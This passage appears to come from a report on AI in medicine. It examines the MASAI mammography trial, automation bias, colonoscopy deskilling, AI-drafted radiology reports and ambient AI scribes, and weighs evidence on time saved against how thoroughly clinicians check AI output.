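Examinations with scores of 1 to 9 were read by one reader instead of two, and they contained only 36 of the 244 cancers found. A second reader normally adds roughly a tenth to the number of cancers that one reader finds. At that rate, nearly 37,000 second readings would have found three or four more cancers. The AI group as a whole found 41 more cancers than the double-reading group.

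Human readings fell from about 2.07 per woman to 1.15, but nearly every examination in the AI group also got a score from the AI. If that score counts as a reading, the total was about 2.15 per woman, slightly more than before. Most examinations therefore still had a cross-check, but the AI did it. Unlike the worker in the previous section, who checks an AI draft less as the AI improves, the radiologist in MASAI still had to examine every image. The AI took over part of the checking rather than the drafting.

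The radiologists also read differently because they knew the score, as Lång and colleagues had intended. Lång and colleagues expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms by being less quick to recall women with low scores, and to miss fewer cancers by being more alert when the score was high. The radiologist could then use the marks to find something they had overlooked, and looking again at a marked spot takes little time.

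The radiologists evidently didn't just follow the AI. They recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women whose examinations had the extra flag, despite the instruction to recall them unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110 they made.

The trial cannot separate the effects of the second readings, the scores and the marks. The way it used AI may matter a good deal, because other ways have produced smaller gains. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, one radiologist with AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists. Lång's team is now running the same AI on images from MASAI's control group to compare how radiologists read high-risk and low-risk examinations with and without it.

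### Where the freed time went

Nobody measured how much time the radiologists saved or what they did with it. Lång and colleagues estimate the saving by assuming that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour. At that speed, the 48,444 readings saved in the whole trial would have taken about 970 hours. Over the trial's 20 months, that is roughly 11 hours a week between 16 radiologists, or about twice that if they had used AI for every woman.

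Even this estimate may be too high, because radiologists may take longer over an image when they know nobody else will look at it, and the AI's marks take time to examine. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a later experiment in which radiologists took 34 seconds over cases with at least four AI prompts and 25 seconds over those with none.

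Hernström and colleagues write that the saving "would free up time" for more complex work with patients, but the trial did not establish this. The radiologists could not use the time to read more screening mammograms during the trial, because the programme decides how many women to invite. However, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that recent guidelines also recommend screening women in their forties and early seventies, which will increase the workload. Some of the freed time may therefore go into screening more women, as the law of stretched systems predicts.

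### Radiologists who followed wrong suggestions

A radiologist who relies on the AI may miss the same cancers it does. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious mammograms looked on the standard scale. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. It was right on all of the first 10, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and then wrong on 12 of the next 40.

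When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 19.8% right, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%. Some of this difference may come from right suggestions improving accuracy, since the comparison doesn't include radiologists working without AI.

Sánchez argues that these numbers show radiologists can be misled, but not how often it happens in practice. The AI was simulated and was wrong far more often than a real system would be, and no patient's health depended on the answers. The simulated AI also gave a complete verdict, whereas in MASAI the radiologists looked at the images before they saw any marks, and the AI never supplied a conclusion.

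*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, July 2026) reports on an experiment with ten readers from the UK's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while the researchers tracked their eyes. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 39%, compared with 71% when they read without AI. They also looked at those images less. The AI's false alarms did less harm, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the readers handled them well.

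A woman with cancer and a low score in MASAI faces this danger. Her images get no marks and no second reader, and the radiologist knows from the start that the AI rated her risk as low. Past data suggest that such cases are common among the cancers that screening misses. Lång and colleagues cite studies of the same AI version in which only 45% of interval cancers had a score of 10.

The effect on a whole programme depends on how often the AI misses a cancer. Suppose it misses one in ten, and readers' sensitivity for those cancers falls by 32 percentage points, as in the experiment. That would lower overall sensitivity by 3.2 points, but a 4-point gain on the other cancers would raise it by 3.6. MASAI's results already include any cancers that radiologists missed because they trusted a low score, and sensitivity was still 6.7 points higher with AI.

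However, the balance could change as radiologists come to trust the AI more. Detection was 20% higher with AI among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest the radiologists had become used to the AI and perhaps trusted it more. That trust helps as long as the AI is right, but Lång and colleagues warn that good results could lead to over-reliance.

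### Colonoscopy without the AI

AI might also affect how well doctors work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to find polyps during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The centres switched the AI on or off according to the date, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after.

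The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

The later patients were younger, though, with a median age of 59 rather than 62, and more of them were men. Younger patients have fewer adenomas and men have more, so these differences partly cancel out. The fall remained when the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other changes over time could still explain it. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer risk, and the number per examination stayed the same.

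In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that the doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the examination rather than simply become worse at it. They recommend regular practice without AI and separate audits of work done with and without it. Budzyń and his co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that only well-designed trials could settle the question.

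However, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a study by Okumura and colleagues that found no decline in unaided detection across more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies over three years. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The study covered only one centre, and its team included developers of the AI.

If using AI does make radiologists less thorough without it, that could also have distorted MASAI, because the same radiologists read for both groups. Their double reading would have been worse than usual, which would exaggerate the AI's advantage. There is little sign of this, since the double-reading group's detection rate was 5.0 per 1,000, about the same as in the programme that Lång and colleagues had used to plan the trial.

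### From the trial to routine use

Many Swedish regions have started to use AI in breast screening, according to Lund University, and so have programmes elsewhere in Europe. Results from routine use are also encouraging. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark's national programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings with AI, and the reading workload fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study was randomised, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gains.

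Lång calls starting to use AI "a rather low bar", since a hospital mainly has to connect the software to its existing computer systems. But in a Scottish study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an old coding error kept the images of 4,992 women, or 29.1%, from reaching the AI.

Software failures are fairly safe if somebody notices them. When the software in MASAI failed to process an examination, which happened 342 times, two radiologists read it as usual. The greater danger is that the AI's scores become less accurate without anyone noticing, for instance because a hospital has bought new X-ray machines. If a cancer's score then falls from 10 to 7, only one radiologist reads the examination, without the AI's marks on suspicious areas and expecting to find nothing.

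MASAI did not test this, because it used one version of the AI with one make of X-ray machine. But an AI's scores can shift in a new setting. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 NHS sites, without letting it affect patients' care, they had to reset the threshold at which it flagged a case.

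Individual radiologists are unlikely to notice such a shift, because they see one woman at a time and interval cancers take up to two years to appear. Sánchez describes an AI for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) that hundreds of American hospitals used before an independent study found that it missed two-thirds of cases. A screening programme can detect a shift sooner by tracking recall rates, as the MASAI researchers did, or by giving a random sample of low-score examinations a second reading.

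It also needs enough radiologists to respond. Going back to double reading for everyone would require about 1.8 times as many readings as the AI-supported procedure. A programme that had used the savings to cut staff or invite more women could not switch back quickly.

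## Radiology reports drafted by AI

A radiologist who edits an AI draft still has to examine the images, but no longer has to put every finding into words. Unlike in MASAI, the AI does the drafting, so the radiologist has less reason to check the draft as the AI improves. Most studies have found that reporting gets faster, but few have looked at what radiologists stopped doing to save the time.

### From dictating to editing

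Radiologists usually look through the images and the patient's history, then dictate their findings, often into a template that describes a normal examination. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes how this changed at Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals in Illinois. An AI model there typically takes three seconds to draft a report from the X-ray, an earlier X-ray and the reason for the examination. The radiologist can load the draft into the usual reporting software, correct it and sign it.

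A radiologist who dictates a report has to come up with each finding. An AI draft supplies the findings and states that everything else is normal, and the radiologist can approve that statement without looking closely. According to the paper's supplement, radiologists at Northwestern must attest that they interpreted the images independently, as they do when they revise a trainee's report. The hospital's system logs drafts, final reports and times, but these records don't show whether a radiologist looked at the images before reading the draft.

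Some hospitals also keep a second reader. In the Chinese study *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists edited AI drafts, and a senior radiologist revised the reports before other doctors used them. The juniors' reports scored 4.36 for quality with AI and 4.12 without it.

### Half a minute saved per X-ray

Between November 2023 and April 2024, 22 radiologists at Northwestern used AI drafts for 11,980 X-rays. Their average time per report, counted from opening the X-ray, was 159.8 seconds, down 15.5% from 189.2 seconds for the 11,980 X-rays they had reported just before they started using drafts. Colleagues who didn't use drafts got no faster over the same period.

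The gains were uneven, and seven of the 22 radiologists were slower with drafts. Multiplying each radiologist's average saving by the number of X-rays gives about 61 hours saved in total. About 49 of those hours came from one radiologist, whose average time fell from 143.5 to 84.8 seconds. None of the 22 halved their time, although a co-author quoted in Freeman (2025), *Generative AI speeds medical image analysis without impacting accuracy*, said that the tool "doubled our efficiency".

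Radiologists also chose when to load a draft. The researchers matched chest X-rays with chest X-rays but did not match cases by difficulty, so if radiologists loaded drafts more often for simple cases, part of the time saved came from that choice.

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues calculate that the same work would take 67 shifts instead of 79. They did not track whether the radiologists used the time saved to read more X-rays, look longer at difficult ones or go home earlier.

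### What 16 and 17 corrections can show

Radiologists later corrected 17 of the reports written with AI drafts (0.14%) and 16 of those written without them (0.13%). The researchers take this as a sign that quality did not change.

But a radiologist corrects a signed report only if somebody notices the error, such as a doctor whose patient doesn't fit the description. Most errors probably go uncorrected. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), reviewers found sentences with errors in 11.0% of the reports written by radiologists and 12.3% of those written by an AI. If 11% of Northwestern's reports also contained an error, only about one faulty report in 80 led to a correction. Many of the uncorrected errors would be minor, but some might not be.

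If the drafts made radiologists less careful and the share of faulty reports rose by a quarter, from 11% to 13.75%, about 330 more reports would contain an error. Corrections would rise only from 16 to 20, which could easily be due to chance. Corrections would have to reach about 30 before a standard statistical test could rule chance out. The correction rate can therefore reveal a sudden, large increase in obvious errors, but not a moderate decline in checking.

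The same problem affects the hospital group's later results for CT scans. *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (Carey, 2025) describes a study of 52,230 scans in which drafts saved 5.7 minutes per report and the correction rate again did not differ.

Blinded peer review is better evidence because it doesn't depend on somebody noticing an error by chance. Other radiologists reinterpreted 800 of the X-rays, half of them reported with drafts, and then graded the original reports. They did not know who had signed each report or whether that person had used a draft. Their grades showed no difference in clinical accuracy between reports written with and without drafts.

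This makes a large decline in quality unlikely, but 400 reports per group are too few to compare rates of rare, serious errors. If 2% of the reports without drafts had a critical error, that would be 8 reports, and even a doubling to 16 could be due to chance. The reviewed reports also came from the first four months, when the radiologists had little time to become complacent.

### Five radiologists who sped up

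In *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports* (2025), Hong and colleagues followed five radiologists as they got used to AI drafts while reading 756 chest X-rays in seven successive batches. The radiologists' reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, and the share of drafts they accepted unchanged rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) reports that they accepted 68.9% of the drafts for normal X-rays and 52.6% of those for abnormal ones.

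Less dictation cannot explain why they sped up, because they had drafts from the start. Accepting more drafts unchanged explains little of the speedup. Even if each additional accepted draft had saved the full 25.8 seconds, that would account for only 1.4 seconds of the 6.5-second drop in the average. The rest must have come from faster editing, faster reading of the drafts or less time on the images.

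The radiologists may simply have learned to use the software. They may also have learned which drafts they could rely on and saved their attention for the others, or they may have started to let errors through. These explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Time spent on the images | Wrong drafts signed unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the software | Stays level | Stay level |
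| Justified trust | Falls mainly where drafts are reliable | Stay about level |
| Less checking | Falls even where drafts are often wrong | Rise |

Researchers cannot tell from reading times and acceptance rates alone whether radiologists are faster because of practice or because they check the drafts less carefully. They could plant the same number of known errors in the drafts for each batch of scans, count how many remain in the signed reports, and track the radiologists' eye movements, as Taib and colleagues did with mammograms. A second group reading the same scans without drafts would show how much people speed up through practice alone.

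Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* quotes the researchers' view that greater acceptance of AI drafts "did not necessarily impact the diagnostic accuracy of the final reports". Quality scores stayed stable for normal X-rays but varied significantly for abnormal ones, so justified trust explains at most part of the greater acceptance.

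An earlier experiment by Hong's team did include readings without AI. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* describes how five radiologists took 34.2 seconds per chest X-ray without drafts and 19.8 seconds with them, and wrote better reports with the drafts. Radiologists can therefore work faster and still do better work, at least when the drafts are new to them.

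### Faster where the AI found nothing

Time savings are easier to interpret when it is clear which cases got faster. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* covers 11 radiologists who read 18,680 chest X-rays in their daily work, for two months with the AI's results and two months without. With AI, the average reading time fell from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds. All of the saving came from X-rays in which the AI found nothing abnormal, which took 10.8 seconds instead of 13.1. When the AI did find something, radiologists took just as long as without it.

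This is a sensible way to save time, since most X-rays that an AI considers normal are normal. But they also include any X-rays where the AI missed disease, as with the low-scoring mammograms in MASAI.

*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference at a hospital in Singapore. Eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays without AI and then, after a four-week break, reported the same X-rays with it. In the second session, software put urgent cases first and turned the AI's findings into a report once the radiologist had accepted or rejected each one. The median reporting time fell from two minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for X-rays the AI classed as normal.

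Twelve seconds leaves little time for a careful look, but it doesn't prove carelessness, since the 11 radiologists in the larger study spent about 13 seconds on such X-rays without AI.

The radiologists in Singapore removed at least one of the AI's findings in 46.7% of cases, which Sridharan and colleagues see as indirect evidence that the radiologists stayed vigilant. But they added a finding the AI had not flagged in only 3.1% of cases. Radiologists can reject a false alarm by looking at the spot the AI marked, but they have to search the whole image to find something it missed. The researchers did not assess accuracy, although they had two reports on every X-ray. Comparing the two would show which findings had disappeared, and follow-up scans could show whether those findings were real.

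The faster process probably helped some patients. For X-rays that the AI classed as critical, the median time from the start of the session to the finished report fell from 563 to 19 minutes, partly because the software moved them to the front of the queue.

### Errors planted in half the drafts

Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) tested the checking of drafts more directly in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*. They had GPT-4 write drafts for 20 chest CT scans, based on the original reports, and insert one to three errors into half of the drafts. One qualified radiologist and two trainees each reported all 20 scans, using a draft for half and a standard template for the rest.

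The median time fell from 573 to 435 seconds with drafts. An experienced radiologist who checked the finished reports found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report with drafts and 0.38 without, or about 8 errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29. If the errors were independent, counts this small would be consistent with anything from about 70% fewer errors with drafts to about 75% more.

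Three readers are also too few to represent radiologists in general. One reader's average time fell from 717 to 398 seconds, while another's rose from 947 to 1,015. The paper gives the total number of errors but not how many of the planted errors the readers left uncorrected, which would be the best measure of how well they checked the drafts. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, right or wrong, which drew attention to invented findings but not to omitted ones. Four of the authors worked part-time for a company that develops radiology AI.

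### Commercial tools in Munich and Beijing

Commercial AI tools that mark or measure abnormalities have also saved some radiologists time without making them more accurate. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes a 2026 experiment by Lemke and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich. Five radiologists with one to six years' experience read chest X-rays from 1,200 patients, once without AI and once with each of four commercial tools.

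Three of the five radiologists were faster with AI, by 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four felt more confident. None of the tools consistently improved accuracy. For fluid around the lungs and for lung nodules (small, sometimes cancerous growths), some radiologists became less accurate with some tools because they reported more false positives. Some also asked for a senior colleague's opinion less often when using certain tools, which removed a cross-check. Their greater confidence is a poor reason to skip that check if they were no more accurate.

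Time savings can also take years to appear, if they appear at all. *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185,044 CT reports from two Beijing hospitals that had introduced AI for finding lung nodules. It compared radiologists' reports on chest scans, for which the AI was available, with the same radiologists' reports on other scans.

At Beijing Anzhen Hospital, junior radiologists' average time to draft a chest report fell from 9.22 minutes to 8.46 in the first year and 6.63 in the second. At Tsinghua Changgung Hospital, it rose from 6.09 to 7.18 minutes in the first year, although the increase relative to other scans could be due to chance. Changgung had no second year of data, so drafting times there may have fallen later.

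Liu and colleagues suggest that radiologists at first spent extra time validating the AI's results and that growing confidence "likely reduced the need for repeated result validation". If so, some of the time saved at Anzhen came from checking less. The researchers did not measure this, and the AI also saved work by measuring nodules and writing standard text. In their earlier research on the same system, accuracy remained stable after a senior radiologist had reviewed the reports. A hospital has no such second check if the same person edits and signs the draft.

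### Drafts as a second reading

AI drafts can also add a check against errors. *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026) reports that clinicians made significantly fewer major errors when they drafted reports with Aidoc's First Read, in an evaluation of more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray images.

At Northwestern, the researchers also had software search the drafts for unexpected collapsed lungs that needed urgent attention, without alerting anyone. It raised about one flag a day, including false alarms, and caught 24 of the 33 cases that radiologists reported to the doctors in charge. A flag was typically ready 24 seconds after the X-ray, while radiologists typically notified the doctors after 24.5 minutes. In one case, the emergency department sent a patient home because a preliminary reading had missed a large collapsed lung, and called the patient back six hours later.

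Comparing the AI's draft with the radiologist's own report catches the most errors if the radiologist writes theirs before seeing the draft, because mistakes in one then can't carry over to the other. But working in this order saves the radiologist no time on dictation.

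## AI scribes that write doctors' visit notes

Ambient scribes listen to a doctor's visit with a patient and draft the note. They save doctors a modest amount of time, and many doctors find their work less exhausting with them. But a doctor who checks a draft often has only their memory of the conversation to compare it with, while a radiologist who doubts an AI draft can look at the X-ray again. It is still unknown how many errors remain in the notes that doctors sign, because most studies of errors looked at the drafts.

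### From conversation to signature

With dictation, doctors decide what belongs in the note and say it aloud. As *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* explains, an ambient scribe works from the conversation itself, so the software makes the first selection. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* describes the steps for one product, DAX Copilot:

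1. The doctor gets consent from everyone present and presses a record button in a phone app.
2. The phone records the visit until the doctor stops it.
3. The AI interprets the conversation and drafts all or part of the note, such as the history, physical examination, assessment and plan. This usually takes less than a minute.
4. The doctor reviews the draft, corrects it and signs it.

Doctors may still have to type some parts of the note. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, almost all the GPs typed up the physical examination themselves because the scribe did not summarise it correctly.

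In Great Britain, an AI scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review does not count as a medical device. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) points out that this classification depends on the clinician's review.

### About a minute per visit

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, JAMA, April 2026) compared changes in working time between 1,809 clinicians who received access to a scribe and 6,772 who did not. The clinicians worked at five American academic health systems.

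For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, adopters spent 13.4 fewer minutes (about 3%) in the record system than the other group's trend would predict. Their documentation time, which is part of that total, fell by 16.0 minutes (about 10%). Work in the record system outside scheduled hours did not change significantly.

Some reports give these figures as minutes per visit, which greatly exaggerates them. If visits last 30 minutes, a doctor can fit 16 into eight hours, so saving 16.0 minutes over that time saves one minute per visit. One extra minute of checking per visit would cancel the saving.

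The average includes many clinicians who rarely used their scribe. Only 32% of adopters used it for at least half of their visits, and those clinicians saved 27.3 minutes of documentation. At four of the five sites, clinicians chose whether to adopt a scribe, so adopters may have differed from their colleagues in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

### Half a visit more per week

Adopters also delivered 0.49 more visits a week than expected. Visits actually fell in both groups, but they fell less among adopters. Whether the extra visits could have absorbed the time saved depends on how much scheduled time adopters had. They averaged 28.2 visits a week before they got the scribe, so with 30-minute visits:

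- Scheduled time: 28.2 × 30 minutes = 14.1 hours a week
- Time saved in the record system: 13.4 minutes × 14.1 ÷ 8 = 23.6 minutes a week
- Time for the extra visits: 0.49 × 30 minutes = 14.7 minutes a week

The extra visits could therefore take up about 62% of the time saved. This share is the same for any visit length, because longer visits also mean more scheduled hours and so more time saved. Adopters also spent about 25 minutes in the record system outside scheduled hours for every scheduled hour. If the extra visits added record work at the same rate, the visits and record work together would take almost 21 minutes a week, or 88% of the saving.

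The true share may be lower, because some of the extra patients may have filled appointments that would otherwise have stayed empty. None of the health systems required clinicians to book more patients in return for a scribe.

Residents, followed by nurse practitioners and physician assistants, saved the most time and also added the most visits. Across specialties, however, larger time savings did not go with more added visits. Primary care clinicians saved 25.0 minutes in the record system per eight scheduled hours and added 0.18 visits a week, an increase that could be due to chance. Clinicians in medical specialties saved less time, 9.9 minutes, but added more visits, 0.67 a week. By the same calculation, which excludes the extra record work, the additional visits took about a tenth of the time saved in primary care and about 130% of it in the medical specialties. The law of stretched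 systems, which holds that people use every improvement to work at a higher tempo, fits the specialists better than the primary care clinicians, although both estimates are imprecise.

Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spent some of the saved time on other work in the record system, such as checking notes, reading test results or answering patients' messages. That would explain why documentation time fell more than total record time, but the study did not measure how clinicians used the saved time.

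### Two randomised trials

Randomised trials avoid the bias that can arise when clinicians choose for themselves whether to use a scribe. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which researchers randomly assigned 238 physicians to DAX Copilot, a rival scribe called Nabla or no scribe for two months. Physicians with Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group. Those with DAX Copilot spent 1.7% less, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

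The physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the effect per visit with a scribe was probably larger. The trial doesn't show that Nabla is the better product, because the plausible ranges for the two products' effects overlap widely.

The other trial appeared in NEJM AI. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* names the New England Journal of Medicine in its text but gives the right journal in its reference. The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone eventually gets the tool, each at a randomly assigned time. The 66 practitioners, from clinics in two American states, spent about 22 fewer minutes (0.36 hours) a day on notes with the scribe. Their work outside working hours fell by half an hour a day, but this result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed the most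 extreme 3% of daily observations. Note quality stayed high, and billing codes for diagnoses became more accurate. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, state that the software company provided no funding.

A meta-analysis cited in *Beyond Time Saved* also found a moderate fall in documentation workload, though most of the studies it included were of low quality.

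### Less exhaustion and more attention

The benefits for doctors' well-being look larger than the time savings. In the NEJM AI trial, a combined score for work exhaustion and detachment from other people fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. Scores for burnout and workload improved with both products in the Los Angeles trial, although its researchers want larger trials to confirm this. Burnout also fell in surveys of more than 1,400 clinicians at two health systems, according to Mass General Brigham's *Ambient Documentation Technologies Reduce Physician Burnout and Restore ‘Joy’ in Medicine*.

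Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the JAMA study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the time saved is unlikely to fully explain the fall in burnout. A doctor who no longer types while listening may find the visit less tiring, even if it takes as long as before.

Patients may get some of the attention that scribes free up. Hassey and Gooch (2026), in *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story*, cite an evaluation of more than 17,000 encounters in the English health service. Direct interaction with patients rose by 23.5%, while appointments became 8.2% shorter. If a ten-minute appointment used to include six minutes of direct interaction, it would now last 9.2 minutes and include 7.4 minutes of interaction. The scribe would have saved 2.2 minutes of other work, with 1.4 minutes going to the patient and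 0.8 to a shorter appointment.

*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that patient satisfaction scores did not change in a pilot at one medical group.

### Emergency departments

*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 emergency departments where clinicians could choose whether to use an AI scribe for each note. They chose it for 8.6% of 315,242 notes. With the scribe, 82.0% of patients who answered a survey gave the top score for how well the doctor listened, compared with 76.6% without it. Clinicians using the scribe typed 722 fewer characters per note, and their notes were about half as likely to contain text copied from earlier ones.

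Clinicians also finished scribed notes earlier, by 3.4 hours for patients admitted to hospital and 6.0 hours for those sent home. However, the first users of the scribe were already quick to finish their notes. When the researchers compared changes over time, the advantage disappeared, although that comparison relied on only 205 early scribed notes. Perceived workload fell sharply, but only 25 of the 329 clinicians answered the survey before the scribe was introduced, and 15 afterwards.

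Clinicians spent as long editing the scribe's drafts as they did editing their own. This measure excluded the time they spent typing or dictating their own first drafts, so the scribe could still have saved time overall.

This result is less reassuring about checking than it sounds, because the researchers excluded notes that contained text but showed zero seconds of editing, which they treated as implausible data. The comparison would therefore have left out any draft that a clinician signed without changing it.

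The benefit also depends on what the scribe replaces. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study of 710 emergency visits in which physicians spent more time on notes with an AI scribe than with a human one. The AI scribe's notes were similar in quality for adults but worse for children.

### What an unedited note shows

In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports their edits to 960 of these notes. The median share of words changed was 9.0%, and the physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed.

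The software counts changed words, so a note that a physician read carefully and found correct is recorded as unedited. The physicians had no concerns about 68% of the 356 drafts they assessed from their own visits, so careful readers could have left far more than 14.9% of notes unedited. Heavy editing doesn't prove careful checking either, since a physician can rewrite three paragraphs and still overlook a missing allergy.

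Of the 356 drafts, 94.7% had no significant error. The other 19 had an error that the physician considered a serious risk if left uncorrected, such as an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain or a false statement that the patient had diabetes. These figures describe the drafts before correction, so they do not measure how many errors remained in the signed notes.

At the same rate, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have contained a potentially serious error. About 8 of the 143 unedited notes would have had one if the physicians had left notes unedited regardless of content, and none would if they had read every note and caught every serious error. Comparing a sample of signed notes with recordings of the visits could show how often serious errors remained, but Taylor reports no such comparison.

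Surveys suggest that checking habits vary elsewhere too. Of the 141 British GPs who use scribes in *Ambient AI in primary care*, 41% said they correct nearly all their notes and 16% said they correct a tenth or fewer. For *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, including 56 who regularly used chatbots for medical documents. These users said they checked an average of 70% of the output line by line, and those who trusted the AI more tended to check less. Chatbots differ from scribes, and people may overstate how carefully they check. Still, 64% of these users had come across an error that could have affected a patient's care.

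### Errors in the drafts

*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) reports a small study of two commercial scribes at MedStar, an American health system. Using scripts based on 11 real visits, medical residents read the doctor's part aloud and researchers read the patient's, while one of the two scribes drafted a note. The residents then found 127 errors, spread over 31 of the 44 drafts (70%). Omissions made up 83% of the errors for one product and 54% for the other. Real patients interrupt, mumble and change the subject more than people reading a script, so scribes may do worse in a clinic.

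Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration compared notes that 11 AI tools and 18 clinicians wrote from recordings of the same five standardised visits (UW Medicine, *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians*, 2026). Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher for every visit, and the AI notes scored especially low on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness.

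The comparison shows that unedited drafts are a poor replacement for clinicians' notes, but it does not show that notes are worse when clinicians edit a draft. Such scores can also depend heavily on the rater. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study of 220 emergency notes in which two ratings of the same note hardly agreed.

*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports on an outpatient trial in which 47% of the staff surveyed had seen the scribe invent information, including medicines and allergies. A fifth of those said it happened frequently. Some clinicians did not consider the scribe's mistakes a major limitation but still stressed the need to review every draft before accepting it.

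Fox and colleagues ran a larger audit in August 2026 of 565 notes that three commercial scribes wrote from 142 consultations. No real patients took part. Of the consultations, 57 were recordings of British doctors with actors, 45 were American consultations from a research benchmark, and 40 were scenarios the researchers wrote. One AI model proposed possible errors, and a panel of AI models tried to refute each one. In 31.3% of the notes, there was at least one proposed error that the panel did not refute.

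Some errors could have harmed a patient. One scribe replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Another recorded an aspirin allergy in a consultation about chest pain, although the patient's answer was inaudible. Two scribes described physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations.

The scribes had no access to patient records, so they sometimes invented names, sexes and dates that a hospital's system might have supplied. Excluding errors of these kinds lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%, but the standard of judgement affects the share much more. When the researchers told a model to count any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, 96.5% of a sample of notes had at least one, compared with 27.8% under the strict standard. The audit included no notes written by doctors, so it cannot show whether scribes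 make more errors than the doctors they help.

### Remembering what is missing

Biro explains that doctors can recognise an error in the text of a scribe's note, but they have to recall the conversation to find an omission, which gets harder if they have seen several other patients since. For example, a doctor can notice "nifedipine" in the note of a patient who takes ibuprofen, but if the scribe leaves out an allergy, nothing in the note looks wrong.

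The physicians in Davis found omissions in 18% of the drafts they assessed, more than any other kind of error. Even this count may be too low, because they typically assessed the drafts about four hours after the visit and may have forgotten some of what the scribe left out.

Doctors also forget things when they write their own notes, but writing makes them go through the visit topic by topic. Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* that this helps doctors organise information and reach a diagnosis. A doctor who reads a fluent draft can skip that step, much as a radiologist can approve a finding without having put it into words.

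The most thorough way to check an AI-written note would be to listen to the recording of the visit. Replaying one 30-minute visit would take longer than the 16 minutes of documentation time that the average adopter in the JAMA study saved over eight scheduled hours. Reading a transcript is quicker but would still use up much of the saving.

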